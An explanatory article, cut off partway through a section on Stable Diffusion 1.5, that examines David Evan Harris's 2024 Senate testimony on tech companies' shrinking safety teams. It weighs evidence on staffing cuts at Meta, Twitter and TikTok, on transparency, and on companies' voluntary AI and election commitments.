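# David Evan Harris's September 2024 Senate testimony on cuts to tech companies' safety teams

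## Who is David Evan Harris, and what did he tell the Senate?

David Evan Harris is an American researcher and lecturer on technology policy who worked from 2018 to 2023 at Facebook, which became Meta in 2021. On 17 September 2024 he testified under oath before a US Senate subcommittee about how technology companies handle the risks of artificial intelligence. He told the senators that the two safety teams he had served on no longer existed, that teams like them had shrunk across the industry, and that companies would protect the public only where the law required it. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), published the next day by the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press, contains the whole hearing, with light editing and some garbled names.

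### His work at Facebook and afterwards

Harris came to Facebook as a social scientist. He had a master's degree in sociology from the University of São Paulo and had spent ten years at the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, according to *David Evan Harris*, a profile from CITRIS, a University of California technology institute that he advises. At Facebook he managed quantitative and qualitative researchers who studied subjects including election interference, hate speech and the fairness of AI systems.

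Large platforms employ trust and safety teams to write and enforce rules against abuse, fraud, exploitation and deception. Facebook's civic integrity team did part of that work, focusing on elections and public life. It had about 300 people in late 2020. Alex Heath reported in The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* that the team was central to Facebook's disputed decisions about posts from politicians such as President Donald Trump, and about the network's influence in fragile countries like Myanmar. Fortune (2021) described the job more narrowly, as monitoring misuse of the platform around elections. According to his LinkedIn profile, Harris's role was to stop attacks on activists, journalists and politicians who used Meta's platforms.

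The responsible AI team worked on the company's own software. Facebook used machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from data, for tasks such as ranking the posts people saw and detecting hate speech. These programs can work less well for some groups of people than for others, often because the training data left those groups out. Facebook (2021) described Fairness Flow, a set of tools the team used to help engineers look for certain kinds of statistical bias in their models. The team was also developing standard documentation for AI models and a method for assessing their impact. In one fairness project, staff worked to make the camera on Portal, a video-calling device, follow people around a room equally well whatever their skin tone.

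Housing advertisements show why this can be hard. An advertiser may choose a neutral audience, and the delivery system may still show the ad mostly to one group, because of what users click on or because other advertisers are bidding for the rest. Meta (2023) described a remedy it had begun to introduce under a settlement with the US Department of Justice. The system regularly measures the age, gender and estimated race of the people who have seen a housing ad, and compares those viewers with the audience the advertiser selected. If the two differ widely, it adjusts delivery to bring them closer. Meta presented this as part of its wider responsible AI effort, to which several departments contributed. Harris led a small group within the responsible AI team that studied fairness, governance and accountability.

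These are the company's descriptions of its own work, and they give little idea of how much influence the team had. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who testified beside Harris, said companies find it useful to tell senators that they have such teams, but usually leave them out of critical decisions about a technology.

Harris became a public critic of Meta soon after leaving the company. According to CITRIS's summary of his 2023 article for *The Guardian*, he warned that anyone with sufficient hardware could run Meta's language model LLaMA without any safety system. He taught AI ethics at the business school of the University of California, Berkeley, and in December 2023 he became a senior policy adviser to the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a civil society group that drafts and promotes legislation. By the time of the hearing, he had helped write two California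 bills on election deepfakes, which are recordings or images made or altered with AI to show real people saying or doing things they did not. Both bills were awaiting the governor's signature.

### Why the senators wanted insiders

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing, titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024). Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the ranking member, the senior Republican on the panel. In a press release distributed by Public (2024), they counted it as the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress.

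Executives had dominated some of the earlier hearings. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Christina Montgomery of IBM appeared at the first, in May 2023. Brad Smith of Microsoft and William Dally of the chip designer NVIDIA came to another, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted. Blumenthal recalled that Altman had sat in his office and assured him that safeguards would prevent the dangers they were discussing. Hawley remarked that executives always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". He thought people who had left the companies might have less reason to give an overly optimistic account.

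Blumenthal also thought Congress had trusted social media companies for years and then done too little too late. He and Hawley had already published an outline for an AI law, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. It proposed licences for companies developing high-risk AI, an independent oversight body, disclosure rules, and legal liability for harm. Blumenthal, the chair, asked the witnesses how to strengthen it. So Harris was speaking to two senators who already agreed with much of what he had come to say, and none of the witnesses opposed regulation. His hardest questions came from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked what good a licence would do.

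Three other witnesses testified with him:

- **Helen Toner**, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, argued that leading companies were seriously trying to build AI as capable as a human being, and that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".
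- **William Saunders** had spent three years at OpenAI on research into controlling advanced AI, and resigned in February 2024. He said the company had repeatedly put speed of release ahead of rigorous testing, and that for long periods he and hundreds of colleagues could have got round its access controls and stolen its most advanced models.
- **Margaret Mitchell** had worked at Microsoft and Google and was now at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though she spoke for herself. Her complaint was that developers did not study their training data or think through foreseeable harms before building a system, and she wanted the government to fund that research and require documentation.

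### The opening statement

Harris spoke third. He praised the framework, said when he had worked at Facebook and Meta, and said of the civic integrity and responsible AI teams, "Today, those two safety teams do not exist." He added that over the previous two years, trust and safety teams had "shrunk dramatically" across the industry, while secrecy had grown and transparency had declined.

It was already public knowledge that Meta had broken up the two teams. Facebook dispersed the civic integrity staff in December 2020, nearly four years before the hearing, and Startup Daily's *Not responsible* relayed a later report that Meta had disbanded the responsible AI team and moved its members to other work. Harris's statement about the whole industry needed more evidence than his own career. When Blumenthal asked whether it was true of every company, Harris referred him to a published report by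 Free Press, an advocacy group, and named TikTok as an exception.

Harris made three arguments in the rest of his statement. First, he called voluntary self-regulation a myth. He said that when Facebook set out in 2018 to show users fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family, TikTok supplied the viral videos instead. He thought AI companies' promises to the White House were a step forward, but he had seen "very little clear progress" in keeping them. He said a law had to state what companies shall do, not what they may do, because many would delay or avoid anything optional.

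He next told the senators that many of the solutions were already in the framework and in bills before them. He singled out making AI companies liable for their products and requiring them to embed hard-to-remove provenance data in whatever their systems generate, so that others can tell AI made it.

Harris's last argument was that Congress still had time. Blumenthal had opened the hearing by worrying that the horse was already getting out of the barn, and Harris used the same metaphor. He said the public had seen voice and image deepfakes, but worse uses of the technology had yet to arrive. He expected realistic video deepfakes, live audio deepfakes that could converse with millions of people at once, personalised phone calls spreading election disinformation, and automated sexual schemes aimed at children. He gave no dates or evidence for these forecasts in the few minutes he had. They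 are a reasonable argument for acting quickly, though a senator could have asked whether the laws he recommended would stop anyone determined to break them.

Harris's written testimony included material that was not in his oral statement. He attached the Free Press report, *Big Tech Backslide*, and quoted heads of AI companies asking for regulation. He used the quotations later in the hearing, when Blumenthal asked whether rules would hold back innovation. Harris replied that if the chief executives were calling for regulation, they probably did not think it would always impede them. He suggested, with some sarcasm, that their lobbyists had not heard about those calls.

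### An insider without secrets

Harris drew on his memories of the industry, published research, and his dealings with lobbyists in the California legislature. Unlike Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee whose cache of internal documents led to weeks of press coverage in 2021, he revealed no documents. He also accused no manager by name. Some of his evidence did not depend on inside knowledge. He told the senators that he had searched his Facebook and Instagram settings for the button that would keep his data out of Meta's AI training, and had learned from other users' comments that people in the United States could not find it.

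This made much of his testimony easy to check, except for his stories about unnamed colleagues and acquaintances. Hawley was right that the witnesses lacked the executives' financial stake in optimism, but Harris had interests of his own. He worked for a group that promoted laws of the kind he was recommending, and two bills he had helped to write were on the governor's desk that day. Blumenthal said that all four witnesses had left their companies because of concerns about safety, but Harris did not say in the hearing why he had left.

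The contrast with the rest of the panel was clearest when Blumenthal invited the witnesses to speak about protecting whistleblowers. Saunders, who answered first, said OpenAI had given every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company. He said anyone who refused to sign would lose all their OpenAI equity, and those who signed could not tell anybody the agreement existed. He wanted a clear point of contact in government, and legal protection for warnings about risks to society as well as reports of lawbreaking.

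Mitchell described having to teach herself when an employee may lawfully speak out and when doing so would breach a confidentiality agreement. She said a person in that position stands alone against a rich company and its lawyers. Toner added that whistleblower laws generally protect people who report illegal conduct, but so few rules applied to AI that many of the practices that worried employees were legal. Someone with a serious concern would have to guess whether it was enough of a financial matter for the securities regulator to protect them.

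Harris did not answer. Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) likewise found whistleblower protections mentioned in the other three witnesses' opening statements but not in his. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by an attendee, lists them among the recommendations of "the witnesses" as a group and does not distinguish him from the others. His silence does not show that he opposed them, since the invitation was open to anyone and Blumenthal soon moved on to whether companies reward their staff for safety work, which Harris was the first to answer.

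### Human-level AI

Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal, the chair, asked the panel to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10 per cent or more. Harris told Blumenthal that the answer "might not be that important for you". His own work had been on bias, on deepfakes and elections, and more recently on harm to children. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had invited him to conferences full of people who had devoted their careers to preventing AI from wiping out humanity. As a sociologist, Harris had found it hard to decide what he thought of their fears, but on policy he found "almost no disagreement". They too wanted liability, licensing and registration, and many also wanted provenance rules because they worried about deception.

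Blumenthal was understandably delighted with this. Researchers who study present harms and researchers who fear extinction have often competed for attention, and a legislator who can satisfy both with one bill does not have to decide which is right. But Harris was reporting his impression of some conferences, and the panel fitted it only loosely. Toner and Saunders were the two witnesses most concerned with human-level AI. Toner's six recommendations included clearer liability but not provenance, and the only licences she proposed were for independent auditors. Saunders asked for outside testing, an oversight body, transparency and whistleblower protection. Both spoke well of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, so their proposals were compatible with Harris's, but they would have started with different parts of it.

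## Had tech companies really cut their safety teams?

By September 2024 several technology companies had closed or dispersed well-known safety teams, and Twitter had cut its safety staff heavily. Harris told the Senate that such teams had "shrunk dramatically" across the industry, which is harder to establish. He said Elon Musk had reportedly let go of 81 per cent of Twitter's staff, and the report he attached to his testimony put job losses at three companies above 40,000, but both figures include workers of every kind, not just safety staff.

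### Harris's own teams

Facebook broke up its civic integrity team in December 2020 and moved the staff into a larger organisation called Central Integrity, run by Guy Rosen, a vice president. The Information reported that Samidh Chakrabarti, the head of the civic integrity team, was likely to look for another role after taking leave.

In October 2021 a CNN presenter asked Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of content policy, why the company had dissolved its civic integrity team before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. "We didn't dissolve that team," Bickert replied, according to a Media Matters transcript. She said Facebook had moved it into a larger team so that people working on elections and people working on Covid could share what they had learned about, for example, labelling posts. She added that more people now worked on these problems. That month Rosen (2021) wrote in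 *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the company's safety and security workforce had grown from 35,000 to more than 40,000.

Harris and Bickert could both be right. A company can employ more safety workers overall but have fewer who work mainly on elections, and that seems to be what happened. Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO* described a core election team of more than 300 people that had since dispersed, with about 60 still working mainly on elections and the others dividing their time. In September 2022 Meta merged Central Integrity with the team that moderated advertisements. According to Axios' *Meta merging content moderation teams for ads and user posts* (2022), this second merger eliminated no positions, but Meta was looking for ways to cut costs at the time.

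Meta disbanded its responsible AI team in November 2023. Some members had already lost their jobs that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Most of the rest moved to the group building generative AI products, and the others moved to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson quoted in Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* said Meta would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development", and that the change would help it do so on a larger scale.

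Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that ethics specialists and engineers understand each other's aims and constraints better when they work closely together, which is a reasonable argument for moving the specialists into product groups. But he also thought a company needed a separate layer of oversight for risk and legal compliance. Moving the specialists doesn't provide that oversight, because people who report to a product's managers are badly placed to overrule them.

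So Harris was right that neither team still existed. But only the responsible AI team had closed in the "past two years", a phrase he used in his next sentence, about the industry. He did not say that both closures were recent, though a senator could easily have thought so. Meta had also disbanded a third group, Responsible Innovation, almost exactly two years before he spoke. Fortune (2022) said its job was to deal with ethical concerns about Meta's products. Harris did not mention this group, and its name makes it easy to confuse with his own team.

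### What *Big Tech Backslide* counted

For the industry as a whole, Harris relied on Free Press's *Big Tech Backslide*, which he called the most comprehensive study he had seen. Hendrix's transcript lists the study's publisher as "The Free Press", the name of an unrelated news site.

Free Press (2023) catalogued one year's changes at Meta, Twitter and YouTube, including the rules they had withdrawn, the accounts they had reinstated and the jobs they had cut. It found that the companies had removed 17 policies against hate and disinformation and laid off more than 40,000 employees and contractors, "many" of them from trust and safety teams. The report was also an advocacy document, with a list of demands for the companies to meet before the 2024 primaries.

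The report's author, Nora Benavidez, testified at a Canadian parliamentary hearing on the day it came out. In *Testimony of Nora Benavidez*, Benavidez (2023) raised the total number of layoffs to "nearly 41,000" and said there had been massive cuts to teams for trust and safety, ethical engineering, responsible innovation and content moderation, but gave no number for any of these teams. A footnote to the total cites Google's layoffs of contractors who had worked on services for YouTube. The total thus includes anyone who lost a job, not only safety staff.

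The companies' own totals also leave the question open. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that 40,000 people worked on trust and safety at Meta (NBC News, 2024), close to what Rosen reported in 2021, before the layoffs. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) cites the same figure. If most of the 41,000 lost jobs had been in safety, Meta's total should have fallen noticeably.

But Meta's figure of 40,000 is a round number that barely changed in four years, so it is weak evidence either way. It is also too coarse to show the loss of a team like civic integrity, whose 300 people would have been less than 1 per cent of the total. Blackwell explains that platforms outsource much of their moderation to contractors in poorer countries, who review hundreds of posts a day and have seconds to decide on each. If Meta's total includes workers like these, the company could replace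 every specialist in election interference with a contractor and report no change.

The 17 withdrawn policies are better evidence because a reader can check whether a company still has a particular rule, but they don't show whether companies cut staff. Harris recognised this distinction when he told Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, that companies had backslid partly by removing people and partly by retreating from policies.

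### Twitter's safety staff

Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. Most of what is known about its safety staff comes from Yoel Roth, then its head of safety, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. Dang (2022), in *Twitter says 50% of staff laid off*, reported Roth's tweets about the first layoffs. The regulator used its legal powers to make the company answer questions, and its *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* gives the results.

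| Group of workers | Reduction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All Twitter staff, first layoffs | 50% | Dang |
| Trust and safety team, first layoffs | 15% | Dang |
| All Twitter staff under Musk | 81% | Harris, citing press reports |
| Trust and safety staff worldwide | 30% | eSafety Commissioner |
| Trust and safety staff, Asia-Pacific | 45% | eSafety Commissioner |
| Moderators employed directly | 52% | eSafety Commissioner |
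| Engineers working on trust and safety | 80% | eSafety Commissioner |

Taken as a measure of safety staff cuts, Harris's 81 per cent overstates the loss by a factor of more than two. Musk cut the safety department less deeply than the rest of the company, but its engineers, who build and maintain the tools that moderators use, were cut almost as deeply as the company as a whole. The Australian figures cover roughly the first seven months after the takeover. The regulator had difficulty getting them and said several of the company's first answers were incorrect, seriously incomplete or irrelevant.

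Twitter defended the cuts after another round in January 2023, saying it had removed roles in areas with too little "volume" to justify them and had added staff to handle appeals, Fortune (2023) reported. Roth had tweeted after the takeover that safety had improved by some measures, but after resigning he said the company no longer had enough people for the work, according to Reuters' *Twitter not safer under Elon Musk* (2022).

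Outside Twitter and Meta, the evidence is thinner. TechTarget noted that Microsoft laid off its whole ethics and society team in March 2023. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) described rolling layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other platforms that had made careers in the field precarious. Blackwell cites an estimate by the profession's own association that more than 100,000 people worldwide do this work, but a single estimate cannot show a trend. "Shrunk dramatically" fairly describes safety staffing at X and in several specialist groups elsewhere. It was also a plausible claim about the number of safety workers across the industry, but Harris had not shown that the total had fallen that much.

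### TikTok, the exception

Harris told Blumenthal that the one company that had moved forward was TikTok, though he said Blumenthal would not like that answer. He had personally seen TikTok hire many of the people other companies let go. According to NBC News's tally from the January 2024 hearing, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, claimed the company had 40,000 trust and safety workers. Zuckerberg claimed the same number for Meta, while X claimed 2,300.

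TikTok did not remain an exception for long. On 14 October 2024, less than a month after Harris testified, a Fortune newsletter reported new job cuts under the headline *TikTok layoffs favor AI content moderation* (2024). TikTok later made further cuts to moderation in a global restructuring that reached South and Southeast Asia. EMARKETER reported TikTok's explanation that automated systems already carried out more than 85 per cent of its removals.

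That percentage is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers only the posts TikTok took down. It leaves out harmful posts that neither machines nor people caught, and it does not show how many removals were mistakes. The posts that are easiest for machines to catch may also be the ones that needed the least human judgement. None of this contradicts Harris's account of the hiring he saw, but it suggests that he was describing a stage in TikTok's growth, and that a company can reverse such a commitment within weeks.

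### Was secrecy rising?

Harris also said that tech companies were becoming less transparent. The best test of this is the Ranking Digital Rights index, which scores large technology companies on more than 300 aspects of their policies on governance, free expression and privacy. The 2025 edition was the first in three years to cover the biggest platforms. World Benchmarking Alliance (2025), which now runs the index, found that companies were stagnating on their main human rights commitments and in some cases retreating from transparency entirely.

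X, which had long ranked first, fell to seventh. It had published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, and had reportedly taken down its old ones, which went back to 2011, according to Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025). It issued a new report in September 2024, the month of the hearing, but too late for the index to count. According to the index, X's decline coincided with its becoming a private company and eliminating its human rights team. For the other companies, "stagnating" is milder than Harris's "decline". The index also mostly measures what a company publishes, which is only loosely related to how well it protects people.

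Researchers also lost access to data. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spreads on social media, a few months before the 2024 election, and X raised the price of downloading its data to about $42,000 a month, Free Press reported. When senators asked how many of its users were under 18, TikTok (2024) answered that as a privately held company it did not disclose specific user numbers. Outsiders therefore cannot compare its 40,000 safety workers with the number of children they are supposed to protect.

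Legally required disclosure has increased even as companies have volunteered less. The Australian figures for X are available because a regulator could demand them, and the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires companies to undergo audits of the risks they create. Harris was right about what companies disclosed voluntarily, but he did not mention that governments had begun to make them disclose some of the rest.

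### The AI laboratories

Nearly all of these figures concern social media. The hearing was about AI, but the evidence on AI developers came mainly from Harris's fellow witnesses. William Saunders told the senators that OpenAI's superalignment team, where he had done his research, no longer existed. Unlike the Twitter employees who were laid off, the team's leaders and many of its main researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed", according to Hendrix's transcript.

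Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, gave a more mixed account. She praised OpenAI's preparedness framework, a procedure for checking new models for dangerous abilities, but said the company had reportedly reassigned the respected expert who ran the team behind it. Toner also described a safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to approve releases. Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of people in India without the board's approval, and the public learned of this from the press. These examples are serious, but they all concern OpenAI and are little evidence of how many people worked on safety at its competitors.

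### Meta in 2025, and the work that remained

In January 2025 Meta announced the largest change to its moderation since Harris left. According to Blackwell's summary, the company ended its programme of outside fact-checkers, moved trust and safety teams from California to Texas, and greatly reduced the automated systems that detect posts and push them down users' feeds. Platformer reported that Meta also added exceptions to its rules that allowed some hateful speech about women, immigrants and transgender people.

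Most of this was a change in policy. Meta could have kept every moderator and still left up many more posts, because it had changed what they were supposed to remove. Meta was also cutting back on automation while TikTok was relying on it more, so machines were not simply replacing people at both companies.

At the trust and safety profession's annual conference in July 2025, several people who still did the work told Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, that their jobs had stayed mostly the same. New child safety laws kept them busy with age checks and AI systems to detect adults grooming children. Newton thought the European law had helped to turn an idealistic profession into "a dull compliance regime", and that platforms had relaxed in the United States, where they had fewer duties. On this account, a trust and safety team can lose much of its original purpose without losing staff, so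 the change wouldn't appear in headcounts.

### Did fewer staff mean more harm?

Blumenthal measured a company's commitment by its investment in safety teams. Cuts to those teams do not necessarily hurt users, and the research on this is weaker than people on both sides make it sound.

X offers the most evidence, but it is hard to interpret because so much changed there at once. Blackwell, citing research by Hickey and colleagues and a book by Schiffer, reports that the average proportion of hate speech on the platform quadrupled in the weeks after Musk took over. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the layoffs from that of the change of owner. Some users may have posted more hate because they expected Musk to tolerate it. And by Roth's count, the first layoffs cut only 15 per cent of the safety team, which seems too little to explain a fourfold rise.

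X also reinstated 6,103 accounts it had banned, apparently counting only those in Australia, and 194 of them had broken its rules on hateful conduct. It gave none of the reinstated accounts extra scrutiny. Julie Inman Grant, who heads the Australian regulator, called the combination of fewer staff and returning offenders "a bit of a perfect storm".

Response times come closest to isolating the effect of staffing. The eSafety Commissioner found that after the takeover, X's typical response time rose by 20 per cent for reports of hateful tweets and by 75 per cent for reports of hateful direct messages, with some users waiting up to 28 hours. X had no automated system for finding hate in private messages and relied entirely on users' reports. The regulator said only that the delays "coincided" with the cuts, but having too few people to read those reports could obviously have caused delays.

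A worse case from 2025 probably had more to do with tools than with staff. NBC reported that hundreds of posts an hour were advertising child sexual abuse material on X, after the company had cut ties with an outside supplier whose software detected it. X said it would use its own technology instead, but Platformer, which relayed the report, wrote that the replacement did not seem to be working very well. A company that has lost four-fifths of its safety engineers may, however, find it harder to build good tools.

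Blackwell held design workshops with 33 safety professionals from technology companies and civil society, who described chronic underinvestment in safety and business incentives that conflicted with it. Their accounts are useful evidence about why moderation fails, but they don't establish whether cuts increase harm. The study did not compare companies or periods with different staffing, and people in any profession tend to think it needs more resources.

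The companies' best reply is that the old level of enforcement was harmful. Meta told a Senate committee that its enforcement was imperfect, and that senior officials in the Biden administration had pressed it for months in 2021 to censor content about Covid. If moderators and their software were removing a lot of legitimate speech, a fall in removals could be an improvement. Critics of the industry support part of this argument. Blackwell's review of earlier research found that automated systems often miss social and political context, and that moderation falls disproportionately on marginalised users. Some of the people most exposed to abuse under Meta's new rules may therefore also have had the most posts wrongly removed under the old ones. Finding out whether they are better off would require counting both wrongly removed posts and abuse left up, before and after the change, and Meta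 has the data to do this.

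## Why did Harris think companies would not protect the public voluntarily?

Harris told the senators that technology companies' incentives discouraged them from protecting the public, but he did not say they wanted to do harm. He argued that a company that gave up users or money for safety would lose ground to one that didn't, and its safety staff would struggle to get promoted. He thought public promises could not make up for this because nobody could force a company to keep them. He supported these claims mostly with stories and single examples, some more convincing than others.

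### Facebook, TikTok and "time well spent"

As an example of competition, Harris said that Facebook cut back on viral videos in 2018, the year he joined, in the name of "time well spent", and TikTok filled the gap. By 2024, he said, Facebook and Instagram were fighting to regain market share with Reels, which he described as essentially the same videos.

Facebook's own account of the change, in Senate testimony that Tech Policy Press published, supports the first half of this. The company began to favour posts from friends, family and groups in its News Feed. It expected people to spend less time on the site, because media companies, sports teams and politicians tend to post more engaging material than a user's friends do. It reported that usage then fell by 50 million hours. If so, Facebook knowingly gave up some of the attention it sells to advertisers.

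TikTok did grow afterwards, from 55 million users in 2018 to more than a billion in 2022, according to a memo by House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2023). But the memo also described an algorithm that used viewing history and other personal data to predict what would keep each person scrolling. Facebook could have kept every viral video and still faced that competitor. A commentary in Tech Policy Press instead argued that Congress had created the conditions for TikTok's growth by failing to pass any significant law on social media.

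Harris also implied that TikTok was the less responsible company, but that depends on the measure used. Clare Morell told a House committee that TikTok's internal documents described minors as having "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively", and that its algorithms exploited this. On elections, however, Benavidez and Karr (2024) judged in *Tracking Platform Integrity on the Eve of the Election* that TikTok was following their recommendations more closely than any other platform, although they had rated its response only "partial" that April.

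It is also unclear whether Facebook's change was good for the public. Tech Oversight (2023), an advocacy group, lists it among the decisions it blames for the rise of far-right extremism. That accusation has no measurement behind it, but there is a plausible mechanism. A feed that rewards interaction between friends may also reward their arguments. According to Rev's *Senate Hearing on Social Media Algorithms Full Transcript April 27*, a senator quoted Mark Zuckerberg's admission that people left unchecked "engage disproportionately with sensationalist and provocative content", though Zuckerberg was talking about social media in general.

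The example shows that restraint can reduce the time users spend on a company's platform, and suggests that a competitor may gain that time. It can't show how often this happens. It is also an odd example to support the laws Harris wanted, since licences, liability and provenance rules for AI would not have stopped TikTok from showing people viral videos.

### Running from the bear

When Blumenthal said that companies' cuts to safety teams contradicted their assurances, Harris answered with a story he said people told in at least two of the biggest tech companies. The companies are running from a bear, which stands for senators and other regulators. The bear eats the slowest, so a company only has to be faster than one of the others. (Hendrix's transcript gives the moral as "don't be the second slowest", apparently a slip.) By this logic, a company is spending the right amount on trust and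 safety as long as it can point to a competitor that is doing worse.

An invented example shows how this could lower spending across an industry. Suppose a regulator punishes only whichever of three companies spends least on safety. Company C spends $60 million, so A and B can escape punishment by spending $61 million each. Then C gets a new owner who doesn't mind being punished and cuts its budget to $20 million. A and B can now cut theirs to $21 million. If both do, the industry's safety spending falls by $120 million, even though C cut only $40 million and the regulator is no more lenient than before.

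Now suppose the law requires each of them to spend at least $50 million, and the regulator acts against every company that spends less. A and B can't drop below $50 million, whatever C does. They also have no reason to spend more, so the minimum may become the usual amount. A real law would more likely require particular tests or safeguards than a sum of money, but the same reasoning would apply.

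Harris's example works only if C is willing to come last. If the punishment for coming last were severe enough, C would try to overtake A and B, they would have to respond, and spending might rise. Harris does not address this possibility. Twitter under Musk is the obvious candidate for C because it cut its safety staff so heavily, but showing that other companies cut theirs because of Twitter would require evidence from their budget discussions.

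Harris offered an anecdote about a saying, but people may repeat a cynical joke at work without basing budgets on it. Blumenthal went further than Harris, replying that all of the tech companies were using that kind of strategy.

### Careers and deadlines

Early in his time at Facebook, Harris told a friend of a friend that he had joined the civic integrity team. The person said the work sounded interesting, but that they never joined teams like that because "you can never show impact". If the team succeeded, nothing happened, so there was nothing to put in a performance review. Harris said he heard versions of this across the industry. He had also heard of managers asking people to show that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies, which he thought was impossible to prove.

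Margaret Mitchell, the former Google researcher, gave a similar account. Nobody gets promoted for "the bad headlines that never exist", she said, so people who work on safety and ethics rise more slowly than their peers and are less likely to reach positions where they could change a company's habits. At Google, developers' incentives favoured launching things, so she and her colleagues partly got round the problem by launching some of their ethics work as model cards, which document what an AI model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

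William Saunders said OpenAI would tell customers that it was going to release a product by a certain date, and only afterwards settle how much safety work to do, subject to office politics. He said it was also reluctant to adopt security measures that might slow its researchers down. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, said the incentive to develop quickly applied to the entire industry, though his own experience was of one company. People inside several companies had told Helen Toner, in effect, that they wanted outside rules to help them slow down.

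This is the most convincing part of the explanation, because people from different companies described much the same thing. None of them had promotion figures, however, and it is sometimes possible to measure how much harm was prevented. A platform can try a safeguard on some of its users and compare what they see with what everyone else sees. Computer security is also preventive work, and companies pay for it because break-ins are expensive. The trouble for safety staff may be that many of the harms they prevent would have fallen mostly on the public, at little expense to the company. Legal liability would change that by making the company pay for those harms.

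### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and research into risks to society. Nine more signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no criteria based on the commitments, using what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

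The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13. Every company reported what its models could do. The eight companies that make models that generate sound or images averaged 84 per cent on marking AI content and related work, the best result for any commitment.

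The companies did worst at protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. The paper elsewhere gives the average as 22.9 per cent, which does not match its scores for individual companies. Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, the promise most closely related to Harris's old job.

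A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise without writing about it. A company may also have scored well by writing about something it does badly. OpenAI had one of the three highest scores for protecting model weights, despite the security gaps Saunders had described. OpenAI may have improved after he left, but the score doesn't show whether it did.

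Harris told the senators that there was "very little clear progress". An average of 53 per cent is more than very little, and some evidence of progress was available when he spoke. Wang and colleagues cite an MIT Technology Review article from the first anniversary of the commitments, two months before the hearing, which found progress on testing and on marking AI content. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just agreed to let a government institute test their models. He had a stronger case that the progress was not "clear", because the commitments included no way of monitoring whether companies kept them, and Wang and colleagues could not tell what the companies would have done without signing.

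### The AI elections accord

Twenty technology companies signed the elections accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, and the number of signatories eventually rose to 27. It covered AI-generated audio, video and images that faked candidates or officials, or that misled people about how to vote.

The Brennan Center (2024), a policy institute at New York University, soon complained that the promises were vague and unenforceable and that companies did not have to report on their progress. It wanted monthly reports that included how many people each company had working on the problem and how much AI-generated content it had removed. Three months into the accord, according to CyberScoop, policymakers and researchers were warning that they had not seen enough concrete action.

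A year after the signing, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared the accord's eight commitments with what the companies said they had done. The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update on the accord's website, and a request from the center. Warner got some information from 85 per cent of them, but only 12 answered the center. On average, the reports they submitted covered about two-thirds of the commitments.

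Some companies reported a lot of work. Google, for example, described election information panels on several of its services and €25 million of spending to counter misinformation. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not say what the teams did about it.

These ratings measure disclosure even more than Wang and colleagues' scores do. The Brennan Center explains in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that it accepted every company's claims as true. Nearly two-thirds of its "not met" ratings went to companies that had failed to submit a report. Anthropic got one after telling Warner about seven of the eight commitments but not public education. Harris advised the center on AI and elections, so its assessment is not independent support for his testimony. The center also acknowledged that there was no direct evidence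 that AI disinformation had changed the result of any major election, so it is hard to know how much harm the weak reporting did.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Harris's most specific example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that anyone could download. Runway had created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Harris said the companies that had signed the Safety by Design principles, a set of promises to prevent the use of child abuse material in AI models, included Stability AI and, he believed, Hugging Face. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding such material in data used to train AI models.

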